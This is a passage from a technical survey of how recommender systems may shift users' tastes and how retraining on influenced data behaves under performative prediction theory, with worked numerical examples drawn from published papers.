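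Jiang and colleagues also separate two terms that people often use interchangeably. They use *echo chamber* for a change in the user, whose interest in an item grows or shrinks with repeated exposure, and *filter bubble* for a narrowing of what the system shows. To study the echo chamber alone, they have the system show the same item forever.

In the simplest version, interest in that item follows a straight-line rule with fixed numbers k and b:

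hₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)hₜ + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, whatever its starting value. The table shows four cases with b = 0 and a starting interest of 1.

| k | Interest after ten showings | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.59 | Grows without limit |
| −0.1 | 0.35 | Settles gradually |
| −1.5 | 0.001 | Overshoots at each showing but settles |
| −2.5 | 57.7 | Overshoots by more each time |

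Real reactions are partly random, and the paper gives a sufficient condition for each of two kinds of degeneracy under random changes. Tastes are weakly degenerate if interest above some dividing level always has a chance of rising, interest below it always has a chance of falling, and these chances vary smoothly with the level of interest. They are strongly degenerate if, in addition, no single step exceeds a fixed size and, at both extremes, each showing pushes interest outward on average by at least some fixed amount.

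The weak condition covers even tastes that hardly move, so the strong definition is the one that matches the worry about recommenders. In the paper's simulation, a user clicks on a shown item with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h is the user's interest in it. A click raises interest by δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. Jiang and colleagues draw δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A negative δ describes boredom, since clicking then lowers interest and ignoring the item restores it. Interest is sure to go to plus or minus infinity only when δ is positive, although they write that this must happen for every item. When δ = −0.01, the average push is toward zero, and a rough calculation puts interest typically within about 0.1 of zero, where the user clicks about half the time. Such a taste still counts as weakly degenerate because, over unlimited time, a rare run of clicks or non-clicks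 will carry it past any level.

### Exploration and the supply of new items

If a user's interests reinforce themselves, the recommender can still affect how fast they move away from their starting point. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each of which picked five items out of 100 at every step for 5,000 steps. One picked at random. An "oracle" had access to the user's current interests and showed the top five items, and an "optimal oracle" had access to every δ and showed the five items with the highest. The other two were bandit algorithms, which learn from clicks and balance proven items against untried ones. Thompson sampling picks items by random draws from its estimates, and UCB tries every unseen item before repeating any. Tastes moved fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and the random recommender. Under all except the random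 one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

Greater accuracy therefore made the problem worse, but adding errors did not reliably fix it. A little random noise in the oracle's rankings made tastes run away faster, because it sometimes surfaced items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the original top five. Only larger amounts of noise slowed this process. A larger pool of items sped it up for the oracles, which had more extreme items to choose from, but slowed it for the bandits, which took longer to explore the pool.

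The most effective remedy was a steady supply of new items, though this helps only if the recommender spreads its showings over them. A platform that shows five items per step and never shows any item more than ten times needs a new item at least every two steps, so the pool has to grow in proportion to time. In the simulations, linear growth stopped the runaway under Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough for the random recommender and very nearly enough for UCB. Under the two oracles, no growth rate stopped it, since nothing in their design limits how often they repeat an item.

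### Tastes as directions

In this model, watching one war film does nothing to a user's interest in another. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, connect items through their attributes. A taste h and an item v are both arrows of length one in a space whose dimensions might be genres or themes. The user's liking for the item is h·v, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. After each showing the taste becomes

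h + η(h·v)v, rescaled to length one

where η > 0 sets how strongly a showing affects the user. If the user likes the item, h·v is positive and the taste turns toward v. If the user dislikes it, h·v is negative and the taste turns away.

To follow the angle, split h into a part along v and a part at right angles to v. The update multiplies the part along v by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone. The tangent of the angle is the right-angled part divided by the part along v, so each showing divides the tangent by 1 + η, and rescaling does not affect it. (The rate printed in the paper's Proposition 1 is slower, but its proof gives this one.) With η = 0.5, repeated showings of one item have these effects:

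| Angle at the start | After 1 showing | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 49.1° | 37.6° | 27.2° | 1.7° |
| 89° | 88.5° | 87.8° | 86.6° | 44.8° |
| 91° | 91.5° | 92.2° | 93.4° | 135.2° |
| 120° | 130.9° | 142.4° | 152.8° | 178.3° |

Two people who differ by only two degrees can thus end up far apart if they start on either side of a right angle.

These dynamics make it very easy to give users what they like. The recommender needs only one item less than 90 degrees from the user's taste. If it shows that item forever, its total shortfall from perfect liking stays below a fixed amount, because the user comes to like the item. Even when the recommender starts with no information about the user and the reactions are noisy, a short trial is enough to tell which of two suitably chosen items is less than 90 degrees from the user's taste. A system scored on liking can therefore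 do very well while learning almost nothing about the person.

Dean and Morgenstern expect what they call *mode collapse* across many users. If each user repeatedly sees the available item closest to their tastes, everyone near that item comes to want exactly that item, so users' tastes end up no more varied than the available content.

### One message for everyone

*A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had earlier applied the same rule to messages that reach a whole population at once, such as advertising campaigns. In one example, an advertiser launches a product on which nobody has an opinion and links it to a value that some people already hold. After five showings, people who share the value like the product and people who oppose it dislike the product. The two groups have also moved further apart on the value itself, although the advertiser only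 wanted to sell the product.

Opinions can polarize without anyone planning it. Hązła and colleagues prove that if everyone receives the same sequence of messages, each pointing in a random direction, then the angle between any two people's opinions tends to either 0 or 180 degrees with probability one. Each person's opinion keeps changing as new messages arrive, but the population gathers around two opposite points, which also move.

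The proof uses the angle between two people. A random message can widen or narrow this angle, but the two effects cancel on average, so the expected angle after the next message equals the present one. This makes the angle a bounded martingale, which must converge. It cannot converge to a value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, because there each new message has a real chance of changing it appreciably, so it must converge to 0 or 180. If two people begin 60 degrees apart, the expected final angle is still 60 degrees, so the chance of ending at 180 is one in three.

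Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, prove a related result for people who influence one another in random pairs, with no broadcaster. The group's opinions end up at one point or at two opposite points, unless the group can be divided at the start into two parts such that every opinion in one is at right angles to every opinion in the other. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and it counts complete agreement as polarization. A population that starts in close agreement will reach consensus.

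With personalized recommendations, users who see different items need not gather around the same two poles. Their tastes may still lose variety through mode collapse, but where each person's tastes end up depends on what the recommender shows them.

### Holding tastes nearly still

Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different objective, h₀·hₜ, which measures the agreement between the user's original taste and their present one. Always showing the item closest to the user's taste fails, because the taste moves to that item and stays there, but a suitable mix of items can keep the taste close to the original.

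Suppose one item is 30 degrees to the left of the user's taste and another is 30 degrees to the right, again with η = 0.5. Showing the left item turns the taste 9 degrees to the left. The right item is now 39 degrees away, and showing it turns the taste back by nearly 11 degrees. The more distant item has the stronger pull, so the two items correct each other's effects. This fails if each item starts 60 degrees away. Showing the left item then turns the taste by 11 degrees, and showing the right item, now 71 degrees away, turns it back by only 8. Pull depends on liking as well as distance, and the user now likes the right item too little for it to make up the difference. For small steps, the pull is strongest at 45 degrees, so a balanced pair needs both items to be less than 45 degrees from the user's taste.

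With more items, let αᵢ be the share of showings that item i gets. The average effect of the mix depends on the matrix

Σ = α₁v₁v₁ᵀ + α₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

and random draws from the mix turn the taste toward the direction that Σ stretches most, its leading eigenvector. The recommender has to choose shares that make this direction equal to h₀. In the two-item example, items at 30 degrees stretch h₀ by 0.75 and the direction at right angles by 0.25. At 60 degrees the figures are reversed. Dean and Morgenstern turn the search for suitable shares into a standard optimization problem, which has a solution only if the available items surround h₀ closely enough.

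The convergence result requires the user to become less impressionable over time, so η, which measures impressionability, must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t. If η stays constant, the user's taste keeps fluctuating. The starting taste must also lie within 45 degrees of the target, and even then the result holds only with high probability.

To do this, the recommender needs accurate vectors for the items, an accurate model of how tastes respond to them, and the user's original taste, h₀. Platforms usually have to infer h₀ from reactions, and every item shown to measure the taste also changes it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that noiseless reactions determine h₀, at least locally, if the items shown cover every dimension. They leave noisy reactions to future work.

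In their model, only recommendations change tastes, so keeping a user's taste at its initial value, h₀, is the same as having no influence. Real tastes also change for other reasons, so keeping someone's taste as it was at sign-up can itself be influence, as in the gambling example.

### When the system's estimate moves as well

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a recommender that keeps re-estimating tastes as they change. It uses matrix factorization, a standard method that describes users and items by short lists of numbers. Write θ for the system's current description of the user and v for an item. The item's score is s = θ·v, and the system predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It shows items with higher scores more often. The user's true probability of liking the item is

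σ(s) + γ · α(s) · r(s), where r(s) ≈ 2.33 · s · exp(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user drifts, and α(s) is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift r(s) has the same sign as the score and shrinks for items the user already has a firm opinion about. At a score of 0.71, where the drift peaks, the system predicts a 67 percent chance that the user likes the item, but the actual chance for a user with γ = 0.5 is 83 percent. At −0.71, the predicted chance is 33 percent and the actual chance is 17 percent.

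The system learns from these reactions and makes its description more extreme, but the user's true tastes are then more extreme still. If the items cover every dimension, the only resting point is θ = 0, where the system predicts 50 percent for everything. From any other starting point, θ gets longer with every average update. Kalimeris and colleagues do not establish how fast it grows.

Their formula makes this outcome nearly unavoidable. It computes the user's true taste from the system's estimate and always makes it more extreme, so the user has no independent taste for the system to estimate. If the system wrongly estimated that someone liked horror films, the formula would make that person like them. The researchers also ran simulations that started from real ratings of films and songs. Predicted probabilities again moved toward 0 or 1, but the formula produced this drift, since the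 ratings set only the starting points. In a three-week experiment on Facebook, users who had been seeing a lot of borderline content interacted up to 2 percent more when the platform showed them less of it, but this does not show whether their tastes had drifted.

### Reinforcement, boredom and a pull back

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how a person responds to more of the same. Reinforcement need not lead to extremes if it is weak enough, as *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) makes it possible to work out. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) describes an opinion h between 0 and 1 in an environment where a fixed share q of what the person encounters supports one side:

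hₜ₊₁ = (w·h + hᵇ·q) / (w + hᵇ·q + (1 − h)ᵇ·(1 − q))

The weight w measures attachment to the present opinion, and b measures the bias in favour of congenial material. If b is above 1, opinions above a certain threshold rise and those below it fall. With b = 2, w = 1 and a balanced environment (q = 0.5), an opinion of 0.6 rises to 0.62 and one of 0.4 falls to 0.38, and both continue to the extremes. If 70 percent of the material supports the first side, anyone who starts below 0.3 still moves toward the other side. If b is below 1, opinions settle between the extremes.

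Boredom reverses the feedback. The more of an item a person has had, the less they want it, and their interest either settles or rises and falls within limits. People may also keep drifting back toward their original tastes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) gives each simulated user an innate opinion. When that opinion has more weight, recommendations shift the user's opinion less, and the user gains less from resisting them by clicking less often.

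A pull back toward the original taste limits the shift but does not remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that the next taste is 0.6 times the present taste plus 0.1 times the original taste plus 0.3 times the recommended item. This is the straight-line rule with k = −0.4, so the taste settles three-quarters of the way from the original to the item. It stays there as long as the recommendations continue. If they stop and the original taste keeps its pull, the person gradually returns to it. A single measurement taken while the recommendations continue could not distinguish this shift from a permanent one.

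The effect of randomness also varies. A random mix chosen to suit one person can keep that person's taste nearly constant, while the same random messages sent to everyone split a population into two groups.

Attraction toward what people consume has some support outside these models, such as a finding that adults on a low-sodium diet came to prefer less salt. The evidence for repulsion is mixed. Hązła and colleagues cite an experiment in which social media users who followed accounts with opposing views tended to keep their old opinions, often in a more extreme form, but they also cite studies in which contact with conflicting views reduced polarization. They concede that their rule, under which a message and its exact opposite have the same effect, may look cynical. For boredom, Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users quickly tire of highly similar recommendations. The 2025 model assumes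 that people have an innate opinion, so its simulations cannot show that real people have one.

Reinforcement and boredom could both occur, over different periods. Someone may be sick of crime dramas by Sunday night and still like the genre more in December than they did in January. A recommender that used only Sunday's drop in clicks would miss the slower change.

### Fitting the models to real users

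Few of these formulas have been fitted to real people, which is difficult partly because steady tastes can produce the same data. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a recommender built on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The simulated users watched whatever the system recommended and gave exactly the rating it had predicted, and the simulation had no rule for changing their tastes. The recommended films still became more alike, with the average distance between their contents falling from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 by the tenth round. A filter bubble can therefore form without an echo chamber, and a narrowing feed is not evidence that the recommender has changed its users' preferences.

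A feed that favours extreme content does not necessarily change what people consume. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan or conspiratorial material, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such material by other routes. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West address this apparent conflict with a model in which users choose from the recommendations according to their own preferences.

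Some recent work estimates preferences over time from real choices. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) models Netflix users' viewing choices. Its model summarizes each user's viewing history, in order, as a current preference state, and separates the effect of a recommendation on a choice from the user's underlying taste. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) models streaming users' choices between groups of genres, using each user's eleventh to fifteenth choices to predict the next five.

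Both approaches let past choices inform later ones, but this doesn't show that the past choices changed anyone. A user who has always loved horror and a user who learned to love it through watching can have the same run of horror films in their logs. As the logs grow, the estimated preference state changes for both users, but for the first user this is only a better estimate of a taste that hasn't changed.

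Ordinary platform records often cannot show how recommendations change people's preferences. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyzes six months of logs from a news app whose users maintain their own preference profiles. The user table keeps only the current version of each profile, without a full history of edits, so the researchers could compare stated preferences with what people read but could not trace how those preferences had changed. To estimate the update rule for real users, a platform would have to record the same people's preferences at several dates and randomly vary what it showed them in between.

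## Retraining on data that the system has influenced

Most platforms retrain and redeploy their models at intervals, using the latest clicks and ratings, without first finding out how recommendations change their users. If the previous model influenced those clicks, each new model partly learns from the effects of the last one. The theory of *performative prediction* analyzes where this process leads. It requires a limit on how much people's data change when the model changes, but not a formula for how tastes change.

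### Predictions that affect their own target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change the activity it predicted. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the first formal answer back to 1954, in work by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. A forecast can change the outcome and still come true if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, at least one such p exists, because the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

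Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, brought this idea into machine learning. A model has parameters θ, a list of numbers that fix its predictions. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that people produce once model θ is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z, and the *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

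PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can be the best in either of two senses. It is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data D(θ) better, so that retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each scored on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as *repeated risk minimization*. If G(θ) is the model that best fits D(θ), the next model is

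θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ)

When the data are clicks or ratings, D(θ) describes the revision signal. This signal records only people's responses, so it may change because of a change in what they want, notice or are willing to report.

### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the model's forecast. For a human reading, suppose a platform predicts whether viewers will like a film. X is 1 for a horror film and −1 for a romance, and Y is 1 if the viewer likes the film and 0 otherwise. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX. The actual chance is

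½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is how viewers lean between the two genres when the model treats both alike, and ε is how strongly a prediction shifts viewers in the same direction, perhaps because the platform promotes films it expects them to like. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and Y.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Retraining sets the prediction θ for each genre to the share of viewers who liked it last time, so θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. If θ starts at 0, the next predictions are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on.

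| θ | Predicted share who like horror | Actual share | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Each prediction matches the share from the row above, until the two agree at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. There the model is exactly right about its audience. A developer who checked it against the latest data would find nothing to correct, although only 70 percent of viewers would like horror films if the model treated both genres alike. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason, since the data that come back never contradict the model. (Their metaphor concerns the model, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the same term for a change in the user.)

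### Why "optimal" is no praise

The performative risk in this example is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The model with this θ has a lower risk than the stable one (0.1833 compared with 0.1875), but its predictions are further from the actual share of viewers who like horror. It predicts 83.3 percent, and the actual share is 76.7 percent.

It wins because its viewers are easier to predict. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the average squared loss has two parts:

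(prediction − actual share)² + actual share × (1 − actual share)

The second part is the loss that remains when the prediction matches the share exactly. It is largest when viewers split evenly and shrinks as they agree more. The stable model's loss is 0 in the first part and 0.1875 in the second, while the optimal model's is 0.0044 and 0.1789. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the genres, which makes viewers split less evenly. This reduces the second part of the loss by more than the model's inaccuracy adds to the first.

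A platform can lower the risk by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by moving people toward data that are easier to fit, which they call *steering*. Suppose the platform switches from the stable model to the optimal one. On the old data, the new model's loss would be 0.0069 higher, but people's response to the model would then lower the loss by 0.0111. The net gain of 0.0042 therefore comes entirely from steering.

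In a more extreme case, viewers conform completely to the forecast, so that if the model predicts that a share θ of them like horror films, exactly that share does. Every prediction then comes true and every model is stable. The performative risk is θ(1 − θ), which is highest when half the audience likes horror and zero when everyone or no one does. A platform that minimized this risk would make either everyone or no one like horror, and would have no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. The model that predicts ½ is stable even though it has the highest risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that a predictor can pass a demanding test of accuracy across groups and still have the highest possible performative risk.

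A lower prediction error is usually good when predicting traffic or the weather, but with preferences it may only mean that people have become more uniform or more set in their ways. The loss measures how well a model fits a population, not whether the population is better off. If the extra liking for horror reflects a change in the viewers' state h, the performative risk also creates an influence incentive in the sense defined earlier, because its only optimum changes the viewers. Retraining changes them too, but without an incentive to do so, since each round only fits the current data.

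### When retraining settles

The film example settles quickly because viewers respond only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 gives general conditions for this. The parameters must come from a closed, convex set, so any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed, and three further assumptions apply:

- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* in θ, with γ > 0. For every data point z and all θ and θ′, ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖². It therefore curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ.
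- The loss is *β-jointly smooth*. Its gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ), the slope with respect to θ, changes by at most β when θ moves by one unit, and by at most β when the data point z moves by one unit.
- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*, meaning that W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′. The earth mover's distance W₁ is the least average distance by which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

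ε is the *response sensitivity*. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares what happens after two different models, θ and φ. Let d be the distance between G(θ) and G(φ), the models that retraining would produce from each. (The sketch assumes that both lie inside the allowed set; Perdomo and colleagues also cover the edges.)

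1. G(φ) fits the data D(φ) best, so the average gradient there is zero on those data.
2. On the other data, D(θ), the best model is G(θ), which lies a distance d away. Strong convexity means that the average gradient at G(φ) is then at least γd.
3. So exchanging D(φ) for D(θ) changes the gradient at G(φ) by at least γd.
4. The two sets of data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and smoothness limits the change in the gradient to β times that.
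5. Hence γd ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, or d ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged. In the film example, β and γ are both 2, so each round should cut the gap to at most a fifth of its previous size. The gaps are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, each exactly a fifth of the one before.

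A second theorem limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L_z when a data point moves by one unit, then every stable model and every optimal one satisfy

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

For films, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. Under these conditions, weak influence allows little steering. However, the bound limits the distance between the models and does not measure how far either model has moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

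### When it alternates for ever

Each of the three conditions matters. Suppose a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the population does the opposite, so the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is below ½. Starting from 0, retraining produces 1, then 0, and keeps alternating. The squared loss is 1 every time, the worst possible. Predicting ½ would give a loss of only ¼ and is performatively optimal, but no stable model exists. As θ reaches ½, the outcome jumps from above θ to below it without ever equaling it, so Simon's argument doesn't apply.

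Such jumps are common because institutions often use cutoffs to make decisions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. A small change in the prediction can determine whether a student near the threshold gets that help.

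If the loss has no curvature, retraining can alternate forever between two models, even when the system's influence on the data is tiny and smooth. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is βyθ, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the model with the lowest loss is −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is 1. The model 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. The alternation happens however small ε is, because the loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit moves from one end of the range to the other whenever y changes sign.

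Strong influence can prevent retraining from converging even when the loss is well behaved. Suppose the loss is (y − θ)², where θ is the prediction and y is the outcome, and the prediction influences the outcome so that y = 1 + εθ. Each round of retraining then replaces θ with 1 + εθ. θ settles at 2 when ε = 0.5, but grows without limit once ε reaches 1.

### When people remember earlier models

In all of this work, the distribution map stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same data, so people always respond to a model as if they had never encountered an earlier one. This assumption does not hold in the taste models from the previous section. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, for example, users who already like an item grow to like it more each time they see it.

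*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets a population's response depend on its previous state as well as on the current model. If d is the previous distribution of data and θ is the current model, the next distribution is d′ = Tr(d; θ), where Tr is a fixed *transition map*. For retraining to settle, it has to reach a *stable pair*, a distribution and a model such that the model best fits the distribution and the distribution does not change while the model stays in place.

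Retraining that would otherwise settle can become unstable when each outcome also depends on the previous one. In one example, the outcome is a single number, and each new outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (current prediction). Without the last-outcome term, retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. With that term, ε has to be below ½, because retraining sets each prediction equal to the last outcome and the two terms add up to 2ε × (last outcome). At ε = 0.6, predictions that start at 1 go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing.

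If the platform kept one model in place until people stopped changing, each unit of θ would eventually raise the outcome by ε/(1 − ε). The limit is ½ because this long-run response reaches 1 when ε = ½. For ε = 0.6 the long-run response is 1.5, which is outside the safe range, but an experiment that measured only people's first reaction would give 0.6, which is well inside it.

When past influence delays the present response instead of adding to it, memory slows retraining but doesn't change where it ends. Brown and colleagues also consider people who move part of the way toward their eventual response in each round. If viewers in the film example move halfway each time, retraining from 0.2 gives 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239. It still ends at 0.25, but each round removes only 40 percent of the remaining gap instead of 80.

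Their theory still makes one strong assumption, that if a model stays in place long enough, people will end up at a distribution that depends only on that model, wherever they started. Self-reinforcing tastes, such as those in Dean and Morgenstern's model, violate this assumption because where they end up depends on where they started.

People also change for reasons unconnected with the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) accounts for both kinds of change. A share w of the data depends only on outside conditions, and the rest responds to the model. The outside share weakens the feedback, so retraining works for sensitivities up to γ/((1 − w)β), which is twice the usual limit when w is one half. But when outside conditions change, the stable model changes too, and retraining has to keep adjusting to it. The total extra loss over all rounds is at most proportional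 to the total distance the stable model moves, plus a constant that reflects how far the initial model was from the stable one.

### Larger models and stronger influence

Strong convexity in θ is a serious restriction, because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids it by observing that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. The squared loss is strongly convex in the predictions even when it isn't in the parameters, and this is enough for retraining to converge to a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier, or to the stable classifier itself if the set of available prediction functions is convex.

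In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how people respond. They measure changes in the data with the χ² divergence, which is finite only if the changed data contain nothing that was impossible before. Under this limit, a model may make some reactions rarer or more common, but it can't produce a taste that nobody in the population had. This fits their main example, in which people revise and resubmit posts that an automatic filter rejected, better than it fits the slow formation of new tastes.

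The original limit can't be improved for plain retraining. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that on some problems the gap shrinks no faster than by the factor εβ/γ per round. They also show that keeping old data helps. In a version of Mofakhami and colleagues' setting, training on the average of the last two rounds of data raises the limit on influence from 1 to about 1.155.

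Old data help most when people overreact against the model, as a simple linear case outside the theorem shows. If the outcome is 1 − 1.1θ when the model predicts θ, retraining on only the latest data makes the predictions swing more and more widely, while retraining on the average of the last two rounds lets them settle. If the outcome is 1 + 1.1θ, the predictions diverge with either method.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that computing a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even when influence is barely past the limit (εβ/γ just above 1). Computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for either problem.

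Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by replacing the single model with a *mixture*, in which the platform picks at random from a collection of models each time it makes a prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Their main theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to the models. It requires only a bounded loss and a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. If such an algorithm runs for T rounds, the uniform mixture of the models it deployed is stable up to an error of the algorithm's total regret divided by T.

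The proof has two parts. First, the algorithm did nearly as well as any fixed model on the data points that arrived, by the definition of no regret. Second, each data point was a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model had produced, so the differences between the sample and the full distributions are zero in expectation.

For the contrarian population, retraining on only the latest outcome gives the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, while retraining on all outcomes so far gives 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which approaches the performative optimum of ½. Platforms that keep their old data may get some of this benefit unintentionally.

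Farina and Perdomo extend the result to people who respond to the whole history of models, which covers every kind of memory described above. A guarantee this broad has to be weak. It compares the models with alternatives only on the data that arose, not on what people would have done under those alternatives. If a feed had spent years making its users angrier, the sequence of models could still count as stable, provided that no single model would have predicted the angry users better. Farina and Perdomo point out that stable solutions can even have the highest performative risk.

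### A signal the model does not move

The results so far describe when retraining stops without saying much about what it ends up learning. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes up that question for cases where influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome for an item x has two parts:

a·s(x) + b·f(x)

The *stable signal* s(x) is something the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video, f(x) is the model's own prediction, and a > 0. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, nine tenths of the outcome comes from the prediction. Retraining still converges to s, but slowly, because each round removes only a tenth of the gap between f and s. About 35 percent of the gap remains after ten rounds.

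When b is 1 or more, plain retraining generally fails to converge. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions restores convergence. Adding δf(x)² to the squared loss changes the update to

fₜ₊₁ = (a·s + b·fₜ)/(1 + δ)

and this converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ. Take a = 0.1, b = 2 and δ = 4. The predictions settle at 0.033 times s, so they are far too small but rank the items in the right order. Without the penalty, the only stable model would be −0.1 times s, which ranks every item in reverse. For b ≥ 0, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the ranking from almost any starting point.

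We can measure the model's influence by comparing its predictions across successive retrainings. If b is constant and there is no penalty, each change in the predictions is b times the previous one. In the film example, θ went from 0 to 0.2 to 0.24. The second change, 0.04, divided by the first, 0.2, gives 0.2, which is ε. Subtracting the feedback leaves μ, the viewers' leaning when the model treats both genres alike.

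This is reassuring only to the extent that human preferences contain such a signal. A video's quality may stay the same while the model changes, but a viewer's taste for horror may shift. If years of recommendations change what people would like under a neutral model, then s has changed, and the calculation recovers the changed taste. Hardt allows the signal and the feedback to vary over time, but then the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates b.

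Retraining can change how items rank even when their signals are fixed, if people are more suggestible about some items than others. Under plain retraining, Hardt's formula for where the prediction settles is s(x)/(1 − b(x)), where s(x) is the signal, with a folded into it, and b(x) is the feedback, which is below 1. Suppose one video has a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2, and another has a signal of 0.4 and feedback of 0.5. Their predictions settle at 0.625 and 0.8, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher because its audience is easier to sway.

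### Looking for the optimum on purpose

Some researchers design methods to find the performative optimum, which is harder than finding a stable model. Developers can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, retraining on the resulting data and seeing whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would also have to know how people respond to every other model, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Ordinary optimization can also fail because of the shape of the performative risk, which Perdomo and colleagues show can curve downward everywhere even when all the conditions of their convergence theorem hold. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most research has aimed at stable models, and optimal ones require much stricter conditions.

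Existing methods learn something about the distribution map. Some fit a mathematical model of how people respond and optimize against it. Others, including one that Lee and Zrnic analyze, deploy slightly altered models and measure how the loss changes. In the film example, a platform at the stable point of 0.25 might try 0.27. The share of viewers who like horror would rise from 75 to 75.4 percent and the loss would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1857. The platform would conclude that it should push further, and repeated trials would take it to 0.333.

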